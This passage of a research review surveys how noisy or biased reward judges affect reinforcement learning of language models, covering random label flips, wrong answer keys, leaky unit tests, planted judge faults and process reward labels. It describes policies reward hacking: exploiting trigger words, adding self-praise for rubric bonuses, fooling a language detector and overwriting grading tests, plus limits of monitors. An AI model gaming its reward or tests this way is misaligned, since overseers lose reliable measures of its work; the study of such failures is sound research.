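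Qwen3 tolerated a lot of group-wide noise. Late in training it was within one point of the clean run at flip rates up to 20%, and two points behind at 30%. Its best score fell to 0.817 at 40% and 0.599 at 50%. Plesner and colleagues write that their estimates do not establish a general threshold, although other papers cite this work as showing that training tolerates 15% noise. At 20% noise, the confidence interval runs from 2.9 points below the clean run to 1.8 above it.

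J is zero at a 50% flip rate, yet the policy still improved on its starting score of 0.487. This is likely because the experimenters never flipped the fixed penalty for answers without a code block, so the policy could still learn to format its answers.

Tolerance also depends on the model. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a standard test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. But Gupta and Joshi point out that Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although the resulting J of 0.4 should only have slowed its training.

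Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with real judges, testing two models that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.871 and finished at 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and fell to 0.652, while that judge's scores for it kept rising. This suggests the policy was learning to trigger false acceptances, but there was only one run per judge and nobody identified what it had learned. Even with the larger judge, the peak was slightly below the 0.880 reached with random group-wide flips at 30%.

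### Judges that made the policy worse

The training study mentioned earlier, in which judges at or below 81% accuracy harmed the policy, comes from Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*. The benchmark tests whether a judge can tell if an answer matches a reference answer. Half of the 2,000 test answers are correct, so J is twice the accuracy minus 1. Yan and colleagues then used several of the judges to train Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics with GRPO. The last column follows Gupta and Joshi's reading of the results:

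| Judge | Accuracy | J | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.0% | 0.22 | Worse than before training |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | Worse than before training |
| Qwen3 4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | Better |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 | Better |

If the errors were random, all four judges should have improved the policy. Yan and colleagues attribute the failures to biased rewards from the weaker judges, and their error analysis supports this. Judges often marked a correct answer wrong because it listed several values in a different order from the reference or left an expression unsimplified. These errors recur whenever an answer has one of these forms.

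The judge's J during training may also differ greatly from its J on the benchmark, because the benchmark's answers came from 22 other models and its makers chose equal numbers of right and wrong ones. A harder version of the benchmark uses answers on which five strong judges split three to two. The Llama judge was right on only 34% of these. Because 29% of them are correct, its J on them is at most 0.07 and may well be negative. A policy that mostly produced answers like these would learn little from the judge, or learn the wrong thing.

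The study used only one small policy, so 81% and 92% are not general thresholds. It does show that a judge with a clearly positive J on a benchmark can still fail to help.

### Wrong answer keys and leaky tests

Errors can also be tied to particular questions and recur every time those questions come up. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied this using mathematics problems for which earlier researchers had used a model's own wrong answers as the key. They trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on these problems. Earlier work had found surprisingly little harm from such data. But when Zhu and Kang checked the supposedly wrong keys with GPT-5 Pro and by hand, they had to discard 16.4% of the data, mostly because the keys were correct.

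When only wrong keys were left, the trained model scored 9 points lower on a standard test than one trained on correct keys. It did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The average drop in score across several tests rose steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

J is below zero on every question with a wrong key, because right answers fail and some wrong ones pass, as with the judge that had the wrong year for the Eiffel Tower. The wrong keys came from the model's own mistakes, so the wrong answers that passed were ones it already tended to give. Its average reward during training was about two and a half times as high as with correct keys, and its answers became less varied sooner. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop".

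They also tried random whole numbers as keys, and the model ended up well below its starting point. A random key seldom matches any answer, and the answers it does match are almost all wrong, so J is slightly below zero here too.

Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries, found that 62% were wrong, and corrected the errors. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. Little of the other evidence here comes from large models.

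Errors that repeat every time do not always do this much damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared two sets of unit tests for the same 250 Python problems. The original set had about three tests per problem and passed some wrong programs on every attempt, while the replacement had about 105 per problem. Zhang chose the main analyses in advance, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each set, and scored all the trained models with the larger set on problems outside the training data.

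The policy trained on the leaky tests finished 0.2 points behind, and the statistical upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points. Its reward during training was 8.4 points higher, with no matching gain in ability. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test set and judged about 48% of them truly wrong; the rest failed because of quirks in the tests. Wrong programs did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds. Two other small models gave similar results on the main measures.

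The difference from the wrong answer keys probably comes from false rejections. A wrong key fails every correct answer, while a leaky test suite still passes correct programs, so J stays above zero on any problem where the suite catches some of the wrong ones. But leaky tests give full reward to the wrong programs they miss, so training doesn't discourage them. Zhang limits the conclusion to small models and 400 steps, which may be too few for a policy to find a rare exploit and start using it widely.

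### Short budgets and drift penalties

Random errors can lower the final score even when J is well above zero. They slow learning, so the policy improves less in a fixed number of steps. They also weaken the reward signal relative to the penalty that GRPO normally includes for drifting from a reference copy of the policy. The policy settles where the two balance, and a weaker reward signal moves that point closer to the reference copy, so more training does not close the gap.

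Rad and colleagues give an equation for the balance point. If the penalty would let the policy that starts at 60% right reach about 94% with a perfect judge, their equation gives about 90% with a judge that has 10% error rates. Here the judge's random errors do limit the policy's accuracy, although the limit also depends on the penalty and the starting point.

El Mansouri and colleagues, in *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2026), measured the loss from random flips using a fixed number of passes through the data and a drift penalty. Gupta and Joshi report that the flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The experiments left out the usual cap on the size of each update, and restoring it in a short test raised the noisy result by about 6 points, so some of the loss came from the training setup.

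### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, one can adjust the rewards to compensate. The backward correction inverts the average effect of the errors:

corrected reward = (verdict − a)/J

The correction rescales the judge's verdict of 1 or 0. When both error rates are 10%, a pass becomes 1.125 and a fail becomes −0.125, so good answers average exactly 1 and bad ones exactly 0, as they would with a perfect judge. The method requires knowing both error rates, and it magnifies chance variation when J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two rates, is small. If the judge passes 50% of bad answers (a = 0.5) and fails 40% of good ones (f = 0.4), J is 0.1, and a pass counts as +5 and a fail as −5.

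The forward correction needs only the false rejection rate, f. In its simplest form, it gives accepted answers a weight of f and rejected answers a weight of −(1 − f). Good answers then average zero and bad ones average −J, so on average training discourages only the bad ones. Cai and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), estimate f during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small second judge. Both corrections have to come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel them.

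Gupta and Joshi report modest gains with real judges. Cai and colleagues improved on a plain rule-based reward by 1.2 to 2.8 points, and El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics after measuring the error rates on labelled examples. Neither group tested its method on errors the policy could exploit.

Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true noise rates for their incorrect answer keys, and it still did no better than plain GRPO. This is because the correction formulas use the same noise rates for every question, so as long as J is above zero overall, a pass always counts for more than a fail. On a question with a wrong key, the correction changes the size of the update but still favours the wrong answer. Fixing this would require knowing which questions have wrong keys, and anyone who knew that could correct the keys or drop the questions.

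### Choosing among samples without retraining

A judge can also improve answers without any training, by picking one from many samples. Random errors do limit this method. With the 60% policy and the judge from the first example, if we sample until the judge accepts an answer, that answer is right 93% of the time, and having more samples available does not change that.

A judge that gives graded scores can do better than one that only passes or fails answers, because drawing more samples allows a higher cutoff. The ROC curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the cutoff moves. At any cutoff, the odds that an accepted answer is right equal the policy's odds times the ratio of the first share to the second. As the cutoff rises, this ratio approaches the slope of the curve at its starting point, where almost no wrong answers pass. If that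 slope is 20, the policy's odds of 1.5 can rise to at most 30, or about 97% right, however many samples it draws.

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit of this kind in *ROC-n-reroll* (2026). Gupta and Joshi note that we cannot predict the limit from tests with few samples, because such tests use only the looser cutoffs. In the filtering example, retraining gets past the limit because the judge makes new errors on each round of answers. If the judge always gave the same answer the same score, repeated filtering and retraining would run into the same limit.

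## Patterned errors and biases planted in the judge

In the filtering example, a policy that started at 60% right reached 99% because the judge made new, random errors in every round. A judge with a blind spot makes the same errors every round, so retraining stops improving the policy before it reaches that accuracy.

### Retraining with a blind spot

Suppose that 60% of the policy's outputs are right, 32% are wrong in ways the judge usually catches, and 8% are wrong in a way it misses. The judge accepts 90% of the right outputs, 10% of the wrong ones it usually catches, and 90% of those in its blind spot. As before, the policy learns to imitate the accepted outputs perfectly, and the judge then filters its new outputs.

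| | Right | Visibly wrong | Wrong, in the blind spot | Judge's accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 32% | 8% | 83.6% | 0.64 |
| After one round | 83.9% | 5.0% | 11.2% | 81.1% | 0.25 |
| After two rounds | 87.7% | 0.6% | 11.7% | 80.6% | 0.04 |
| Limit | 88.2% | 0% | 11.8% | 80.6% | 0 |

The visibly wrong outputs almost disappear after two rounds. But blind-spot errors pass as often as right answers do, so the ratio between them stays at 8 to 60, and the policy can never be right more than 60/68 (88.2%) of the time. This limit is higher than the judge's initial accuracy of 83.6%, which does not determine it. A judge that caught every visible error would start at 86.8% accuracy and bring the policy to the same limit, in one round instead of several.

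The first round's result does little to reveal that the judge's errors are patterned. The judge initially accepts 26% of all wrong outputs. If those false acceptances were spread randomly across wrong outputs, the first round would still bring the policy to 83.9%, but the next two would bring it to 94.7% and 98.4%.

A slightly worse blind spot removes the plateau. If the judge accepted 95% of blind-spot errors and 90% of right answers, the policy's accuracy would peak at 86.6% after two rounds and then slowly decline. After 38 rounds, more than half of its outputs would be wrong.

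*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) proves a similar result for linear regression. Repeated retraining on verified data converges to the verifier's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. If the verifier's bias is small, early rounds can still help by reducing random variation.

Imitation keeps the ratio of right answers to blind-spot errors fixed, but reinforcement learning can change it, because an update on one output also changes the probability of others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive when errors make up a growing share of accepted outputs. They assume that the judge never rejects a right answer and that the policy follows the exact gradient of the reward. The share then grows whenever

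(e − c)·(c − r) + q·|e − c|² > 0

Here *q* is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The vectors *e*, *c* and *r* are the gradients of the log-probability of accepted errors, correct answers and rejected answers. Each gives the change in the policy's parameters that would make that group more likely. The second term is never negative and increases with *q*, so errors that are already common tend to become more common. The first term is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct ones. For example, confident wording might be rare in rejected answers, common in correct ones and most common in errors that the judge misses. Training toward confident wording would then raise the probability of those errors most.

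No one can detect a judge's blind spot from its verdicts alone. If the policy writes the same outputs and the judge gives the same verdicts in two cases, the rewards, updates and logs are identical, even if some outputs the judge accepts are wrong in one case and right in the other. A monitor that uses only this record therefore raises the alarm equally often in both. Moya and colleagues prove this, and also that no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing right answers. Such a guarantee requires correct labels from outside for at least some of the accepted outputs.

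Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, fine-tuned a small model on a larger model's corrections to its mathematics answers. In a single run, the judge's estimate of the system's error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. In separate tests without training, the same judge accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55% of those from a 14-billion-parameter model, so a judge may miss a larger share of wrong answers as the policy becomes more capable.

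### Faults planted in an arithmetic judge

In ordinary training, researchers seldom know which of a judge's many errors changed the policy. Egashira and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with a judge that was always right and adding known faults. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, so a program could check every answer. They trained two models with a variant of GRPO for 500 steps, with four answers to each question and new questions at every step. The table shows the percentage of 500 new questions that each model answered correctly at the first attempt:

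| Planted fault | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 | – |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | – |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Fails half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Fails right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
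| Passes any answer with a certain polite word | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Passes any answer with a certain coding word | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

In a delay, the policy learns more slowly but ends up near the result of clean training, although OLMo3 was still 13.5 points behind after random false rejections. In a plateau, the true reward rises but stops well short of that result. In a collapse, the true reward falls, in these runs almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the main runs with three random seeds, and in shorter runs with a 32-billion-parameter model.

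The plateau occurs because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers with identical scores. With the 10% tolerance, the judge was accepting almost every answer by about step 50, so learning stopped even though many answers were still wrong.

A policy that has plateaued may still solve most of the problems if given several attempts. With 16 attempts at each question, the Qwen3 model trained with the polite-word fault produced at least one right answer for 90.0% of the questions, compared with 91.0% for the cleanly trained model. The model trained with the coding-word fault did so for only 4.0%.

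False rejections did much less damage, even when nearly universal. In one test the judge marked every English answer wrong, so at first it rejected almost all right answers and J was close to zero. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo3 learned to fool the language detector. Both models could avoid the rejections by changing only how they wrote. That would not work against a judge that rejected every answer on some subject.

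### Conditional advantage

The polite word and the coding word were both triggers, meaning the judge passed any answer containing them. The results differed because each policy learned a different habit along with its word. One policy put the polite word at the start of an answer and then worked through the sum as usual. The other, which learned the coding word, wrote something that looked like a program and made up the program's output.

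Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger *t*:

C(t) = (1/n) × sum of A*(y) over the *n* outputs *y* that contain *t*

A*(y) is the advantage that output *y* would get from a correct judge. So C(t) is positive if outputs with the trigger tend to be better than other outputs for the same question, and negative if they tend to be worse. In the earlier group of four answers, where only the first is good, a trigger that appears in the first two has a conditional advantage of about +0.58, the average of +1.73 and −0.58. A trigger that appears only in the second and third has a conditional advantage of −0.58.

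To test the idea, they chose 51 three-token phrases that OLMo3 already used in 5% to 15% of its answers. They trained a separate copy of the model with each phrase as the trigger. These four runs illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a step of the sum | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| Repeats part of the instructions | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
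| Introduces the first step | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| Announces a check of the work | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The initial error rate cannot explain these results. Most answers were wrong at first, and the judge wrongly passed those that contained the phrase, so its false acceptance rate started close to the share of answers containing the phrase. The first two judges in the table therefore started with similar error rates, but the policy trained with one reached 0.68 and the policy trained with the other fell to 0.02.

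The trigger's frequency and its conditional advantage predict the outcome better together. A frequent trigger with a negative conditional advantage causes collapse, because the policy is often rewarded for a habit that produces wrong answers. In the run with the repeated instructions, the policy ended up copying the prompt repeatedly instead of answering. A trigger with a positive conditional advantage spreads along with correct working until every answer passes and learning stops. This can happen even if the trigger is rare at first, because training on right answers makes it more common.

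A rare trigger phrase with a negative conditional advantage tends to disappear, and training proceeds almost as it would with a faultless judge. This is a little surprising, because the judge passes every answer containing the phrase, so each scores at least its group's average. Perhaps the correct answers without the phrase, which are more numerous, change the model's overall style of working, and the phrase disappears with the old style.

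Gupta and Joshi write that the loss follows the product of conditional advantage and starting frequency. The four runs in the table do not fit a simple product, since the run with the second-lowest product had the highest final reward. Each phrase had only one run, and a time limit cut 18 of the 51 runs short. Calculating the conditional advantage requires a correct judge and a known trigger, so the measure is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one.

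The outcome also depends on the policy. When Egashira and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model that had already learned to follow instructions, the model never wrote the coding word, so that fault had no effect. But rewarding nearly right answers, which had only made the other models plateau, made this one collapse unless the tolerance was extremely tight. They suspect this happened because the model could already produce nearly right answers and gained little from being rewarded for them.

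### Smaller faults with worse results

Suppose the right answer to a sum is 79.637 and the judge accepts anything within 10% of it, from about 71.7 to 87.6. A second judge that accepts only the upper half of that range passes fewer wrong answers, so its false acceptance rate starts lower. Yet when Egashira and colleagues cut an accepted range in half this way, the policy did worse, especially OLMo3. The half range accepts errors on only one side of the right answer, so its rewards consistently push the policy to that side, whereas the full range does not favour guessing high or low.

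Training suffered less when the fault was less reliable. When the coding word triggered a false acceptance only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. One run began to fail and then recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the word and learned almost as well as with a correct judge. A bad habit seems to displace a good one only when it is rewarded fairly consistently.

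Some triggers are hard for a policy to hit. A judge that passed any answer whose length was within a certain interval mostly caused only a delay, because the policy did not learn to control its length well enough. The fault did more harm when the interval was wide or close to the length of the policy's normal answers.

Two faults can also interact. When the judge both rejected answers in English and passed any answer containing the polite English word, Qwen3 switched to Chinese and so stopped writing the word. The two faults only delayed Qwen3's training, but OLMo3 collapsed completely under them.

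### Occasional use of a correct judge

A correct judge may be too expensive to use throughout training, so Egashira and colleagues tried one on only some steps. For faults that caused a plateau, using the correct judge on one step in ten mostly reduced the plateau to a delay. For the coding word, this only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took a correct judge on every second step.

In most cases, the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working. Once every answer contains the trigger, the faulty judge passes them all, so the training steps it scores produce almost no updates and nearly all further learning comes from the correct judge. This also means the policy has not unlearned the exploit, so it would probably have no protection if the correct checks stopped and new training made wrong answers with the trigger more common.

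### Bonuses planted in a rubric judge

A judge that scores open-ended answers can also favour features that the rubric does not mention. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built such a bias from two judges. One scored the answer against the rubric, and the other looked for a single planted feature. The policy's reward was

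reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on either general instructions or health questions. The four features were particular words, a fixed layout, a warm tone and praise for the answer itself, giving eight combinations of task and bias. They counted a bias as exploited when the bonus clearly raised the average reward and the feature was common among the highest-scoring outputs.

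| Task and bias | Exploited from step | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, no bias | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Instructions, warm tone | Never | – | – |
| Health, no bias | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health, warm tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
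| Health, particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Health, fixed layout | Never | – | – |

Before training, the model scored 31.7 on the instruction benchmark and 42.8 on the health benchmark.

The odds ratio plays much the same role here as conditional advantage does in the arithmetic experiments. It is the odds that a successful output has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one has it, using only the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful outputs. Within each task, the policy exploited the biases in order of their odds ratios, from highest to lowest. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary learning makes a feature more common if it accompanies good work, so the policy discovers the bonus sooner.

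Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful outputs, but the policy still learned it after more than 450 steps. In the arithmetic experiments, rare triggers that accompanied wrong answers usually disappeared. The form of the reward may explain the difference. A correct sum scores 1 with or without the trigger, so the trigger stops helping as the policy improves. With the biased judge, a good answer scores higher if it includes self-praise, so the incentive remains even as the policy improves. The bias that took longest to discover did the most damage, leaving the model below its starting score on both tasks.

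Wang and colleagues think the policy never exploited the other two biases because the features were rare in their tasks. People seldom follow an instruction with a blessing or force a complex medical answer into a fixed layout. Longer training might have uncovered these biases too. Once a policy has found a feature, how quickly it spreads depends partly on how hard it is to produce. The fixed layout was the slowest to spread, and Qwen3-4B produced it 66% of the time when prompted directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

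The choice of feature affected when exploitation began more than the size of the bonus did. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the start of exploitation from step 133 to step 70 for particular words in health answers, and from step 316 to step 262 for the layout in instruction answers.

These results come from one small policy, and the rubric judge that supplied the "clean" scores was also a model. To check that judge, two of the researchers scored outputs from 24 training steps. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

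Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that looks for exploitation in the training logs without seeing the clean scores. The best version flagged all six exploited biases and identified when each began to within 20 steps on average. This is consistent with the proof by Moya and colleagues, which rules out a guarantee for a monitor with no other information about correctness. The agent could read the outputs and recognise that self-praise, for instance, does not make an answer better. It would have more difficulty detecting exploitation if the judge's blind spot were plausible false statements. Because all six test runs contained exploitation, they can't be used to estimate the agent's false alarm rate.

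### A preference passed on through labels

A judge's labels can change a policy even when they have nothing to do with the quality of its outputs. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, asked a neutral copy of Qwen2.5-7B to continue sequences of numbers and kept five valid continuations for each prompt. The judge was another copy of the same model, with an instruction saying that it loved a certain animal, such as cats. It gave each continuation the score

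score = log P(numbers | judge that loves cats) − log P(numbers | neutral judge)

The highest-scoring continuation became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one the dispreferred answer. The policy was then trained on these pairs with DPO. The pairs included neither the judge's instruction nor any text about animals, and each gave the policy only one bit of information from the judge, namely which list was better.

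Magistrali and colleagues used two comparison models. The control was trained on pairs chosen by a judge with no favourite animal, and the "swapped" model was trained on the biased judge's pairs with every label reversed. The swapped model is the cleaner comparison because it was trained on exactly the same lists of numbers. They then asked each model to choose its favourite from five animals, using many versions of the question, and measured the probability of each choice.

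| Judge's favourite | Change in preference against control, normal labels | Change against control, swapped labels | Questions on which the normal model favoured the animal more than the swapped model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 82% |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 96% |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 52% |

When the judge favoured cats or lions, training on its labels moved the policy toward that animal, and training on swapped labels moved it away. For pandas, the effect was close to zero. For cats and lions, the difference between normal and swapped labels was much smaller when the policy was trained only to imitate the preferred lists.

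These labels are unrelated to how well a list continues the sequence, so J is about zero. But J measures only the average relation between labels and quality, and these labels were consistently related to something else. The policy could therefore do more than drift at random, which is all the theory of random errors predicts when J is near zero.

The abstract's claim that the effect grows stronger over repeated rounds of training held for imitation but not for DPO, where the effect was weaker in the second round for all three animals. For cats, the difference between normal and swapped labels fell from 13.3 to 8.2.

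The scoring method also made the signal unusually strong. Subtracting the neutral judge's score removes nearly everything except the planted preference, and taking the extremes of five continuations magnifies what remains. Most model judges read two answers and name the better one. When Magistrali and colleagues tried that method with the original judge, the effect did not appear, and the normal model usually favoured the animal less than the swapped model did. Judges with the preference trained into them gave mixed results. The experiment therefore shows that labels alone can pass on a preference, but is weak evidence that ordinary judges do so by accident.

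Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found the effect without the subtraction. They used GRPO to train models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the reward was the judge's log-probability for a list of numbers or invented words. In 17 of 48 settings, the policy's preference moved significantly toward the judge's favourite animal. When they removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges with different favourites, the effect disappeared in both settings they tested.

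They also explain why the transfer occurs in some settings and not others. To a first approximation, one training step changes the policy's preference by

change in preference ≈ η × sum of A(y)·k(y) over the outputs *y*

where η is the learning rate, A(y) is the output's advantage and k(y) is how much more likely the output becomes when the policy moves toward the preference. A judge's bias therefore reaches the policy only if it favours outputs with a high k(y). These outputs need have no visible connection with the preference. Judges built on a different model, or on a larger one from the same family, also let their favourite animal affect the scores, but they favoured different lists, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer from any of them.

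The effects were small. A typical shift changed the relative probability of the two animals by about 7%. Kim and Choi sampled the model's answers in twelve settings; the answers changed in only two, and neither change was significant after correction for multiple tests. In further experiments, judges that preferred harsh or rude answers made one of the two models up to one percentage point more likely to describe itself that way. In some settings, the policy moved away from the judge's preference.

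### Structure and rate

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that an error's structure determines the kind of effect it has on training, and its rate determines the size. Random errors mostly slow learning. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Errors tied to particular inputs, such as wrong answer keys and leaky tests, fall in between, causing either a gradual loss or little change.

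The experiments with planted faults support this, but they also show that "rate" can mean either the share of early outputs that a judge gets wrong or how reliably a trigger works. The share of wrong judgments predicted very little in the arithmetic experiments, but the trigger's reliability made the difference between collapse and nearly normal learning. A judge's average accuracy doesn't show whether a trigger exists or how reliably it works.

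Faults that nobody planted can have similar effects. In one study in the survey, a policy trained on mathematics with a pass-or-fail judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, usually after it learned to submit nothing. In another, the policy could overwrite the tests that graded it, but only two of eight models learned to do so without first seeing examples. Whether a policy learns to exploit an error therefore depends on the policy and on chance.

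Gupta and Joshi call the evidence "strong in a narrow set of settings and thin outside them". Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters, most of the tasks were mathematical, and several of the main results rest on one run or one pairing of policy and judge. The survey took its distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues, so the categories were not an independent finding. Because the studies used different methods, Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction and type of effect, not its size.

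They describe the lack of a theory for exploitable errors under GRPO as the largest gap. Moya and colleagues fill part of it, but their theory covers plain gradient ascent without GRPO's comparison within groups. Evidence on defences is also limited. Only seven of the studies tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, and each used a single task or a few models.

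## Step labels in mathematical reasoning

Process reward models score each step of a solution given the problem and the steps before it. Their errors are unintended, unlike the faults that researchers chose for the arithmetic and rubric judges. Most work on these models concerns mathematics, where a program can usually check the final answer against a key but cannot identify which step went wrong. A step is normally the text the policy writes between two blank lines, so the policy controls how many steps a solution has and where each one begins.

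### Three sources of labels

A step judge needs many labelled steps to learn from. People labelled the steps in PRM800K, a public dataset from 2023. Human labels are expensive and still contain mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong.

Completion-based labels, which papers call Monte Carlo estimation, come from having a model finish the solution several times from a given step. A program then checks the final answers, so no one has to read the step. A "hard" label marks the step correct if any completion reaches the right answer, and a "soft" label is the share of completions that do. The third option is to have a language model read and judge each step.

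Completion-based labels can be wrong in both directions. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101, and the solution goes:

1. 10101 = 3 × 3367.
2. 3367 = 7 × 481.
3. 481 is prime.
4. The sum is 3 + 481 = 484.

Step 3 is false because 481 = 13 × 37, and the right answer is 3 + 37 = 40. To label step 3, a model completes the solution eight times from that step. If each completion has a 20% chance of rechecking 481 and fixing the mistake, at least one of the eight will reach 40 about 83% of the time, and the hard label will then mark the false step as correct.

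Suppose the completing model usually mistakes 481 for a prime and reaches the correct answer, 40, from step 2 only 10% of the time. All eight completions then fail about 43% of the time, and when they do, step 2 is labeled false even though it is true. A completing model that is better at noticing mistakes makes fewer false rejections but more false acceptances.

The problem is adapted from Xie, Xu and colleagues' *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026). A judge they trained on completion-based labels gave the claim about 481 a score of 88.9 out of 100. In another problem, it gave only 40.3 to a correct conversion of the base-3 number 212 to 23. They also compared hard labels from seven completing models with the human labels in PRM800K and found only 61% to 67% agreement. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, agreed with the human labels slightly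 less often than two models with 1.5 billion. Mistakes in the human labels account for some of the disagreement.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained one judge on each source of labels. They tested the judges on ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The table gives the percentages of flawed and of correct solutions that each judge assessed correctly, for the easiest of the four problem sets (school word problems) and the hardest (olympiad problems). F1 is the harmonic mean of these two percentages, averaged over all four sets.

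| Source of labels | Solutions labelled | School: first error found | School: correct solutions passed | Olympiad: first error found | Olympiad: correct solutions passed | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 53.1 | 95.3 | 29.8 | 86.3 | 56.5 |
| Another model | 860,000 | 44.0 | 99.0 | 22.3 | 95.4 | 46.5 |
| Completions | 860,000 | 62.3 | 91.2 | 12.1 | 54.4 | 40.1 |

Completion-based labels worked best on the school problems and worst on the olympiad problems, where the judge reported an error in 46% of the correct solutions. The completing model would explain this if it often fails on hard problems, causing correct steps to be labeled as wrong. The judge trained on another model's labels tended to miss errors at both levels. The comparison between these two judges is the most reliable because they were trained on the same solutions, while the human labels covered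 different ones.

The ranking reversed when Zhang and colleagues used the judges to pick the best of eight answers and scored only the final answers. The completion-trained judge averaged 65.9%, the model-trained one 65.3% and the human-trained one 64.9%. All three did worse than taking the most common answer, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues explain that completions estimate whether a solution will reach the correct answer, not whether the current step is correct. A test on final answers favours a judge that has learned to predict whether a solution will succeed.

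They then kept only the solutions where the completions and the labelling model located the first error at the same step. This discarded about 60% of the data, yet a judge trained on the rest did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the model's labels. The team used the filter to build Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scores an F1 of 73.5 in Xie and colleagues' comparison. Several of the training experiments below use this judge, so unusually poor labels do not explain their failures.

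### Cleaning up completion-based labels

Xie and colleagues tried to remove each kind of error separately. To reduce false acceptances, they used a language model to check whether each completion that reached the right answer did so by correcting the step in question. If it did, they no longer counted it in that step's favour. For example, a completion containing "481 is actually 13 × 37" would no longer count in favour of step 3.

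False rejections are harder to catch this way because a failed completion contains no sign that the earlier step was right. To correct them, Xie and colleagues train a judge on the labels and use it to score the same steps. When a score differs from the label by more than a set threshold, they replace the label with the score. They then train again, for three rounds in all.

The first measure raised the average F1 from 30.4 to 44.3, and the second raised it to 57.4. On olympiad problems, the judge found 32.9% of first errors, up from 12.9%, but passed only 61.9% of correct solutions, up from 54.6%. Most of the gain on these problems came from fewer false acceptances, and the judge still marked errors in more than a third of the correct solutions.

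The relabelling assumes that when judge and label disagree strongly, the label is more likely to be wrong. This is reasonable when label errors are scattered, but not when the completing model makes systematic errors, because the judge then learns the wrong labels. *SCAN* (2025) also trains a judge on noisy completion-based labels, and Xie and colleagues object that its corrections depend on completions from one fixed model. They did not use their own judge for reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether a policy trained with it would exploit new errors.

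### Crediting the sum or the lowest score

Training on step scores r₁, …, rₙ requires a rule for how much credit each step receives. The usual rule credits step *t* with its own score and all later ones:

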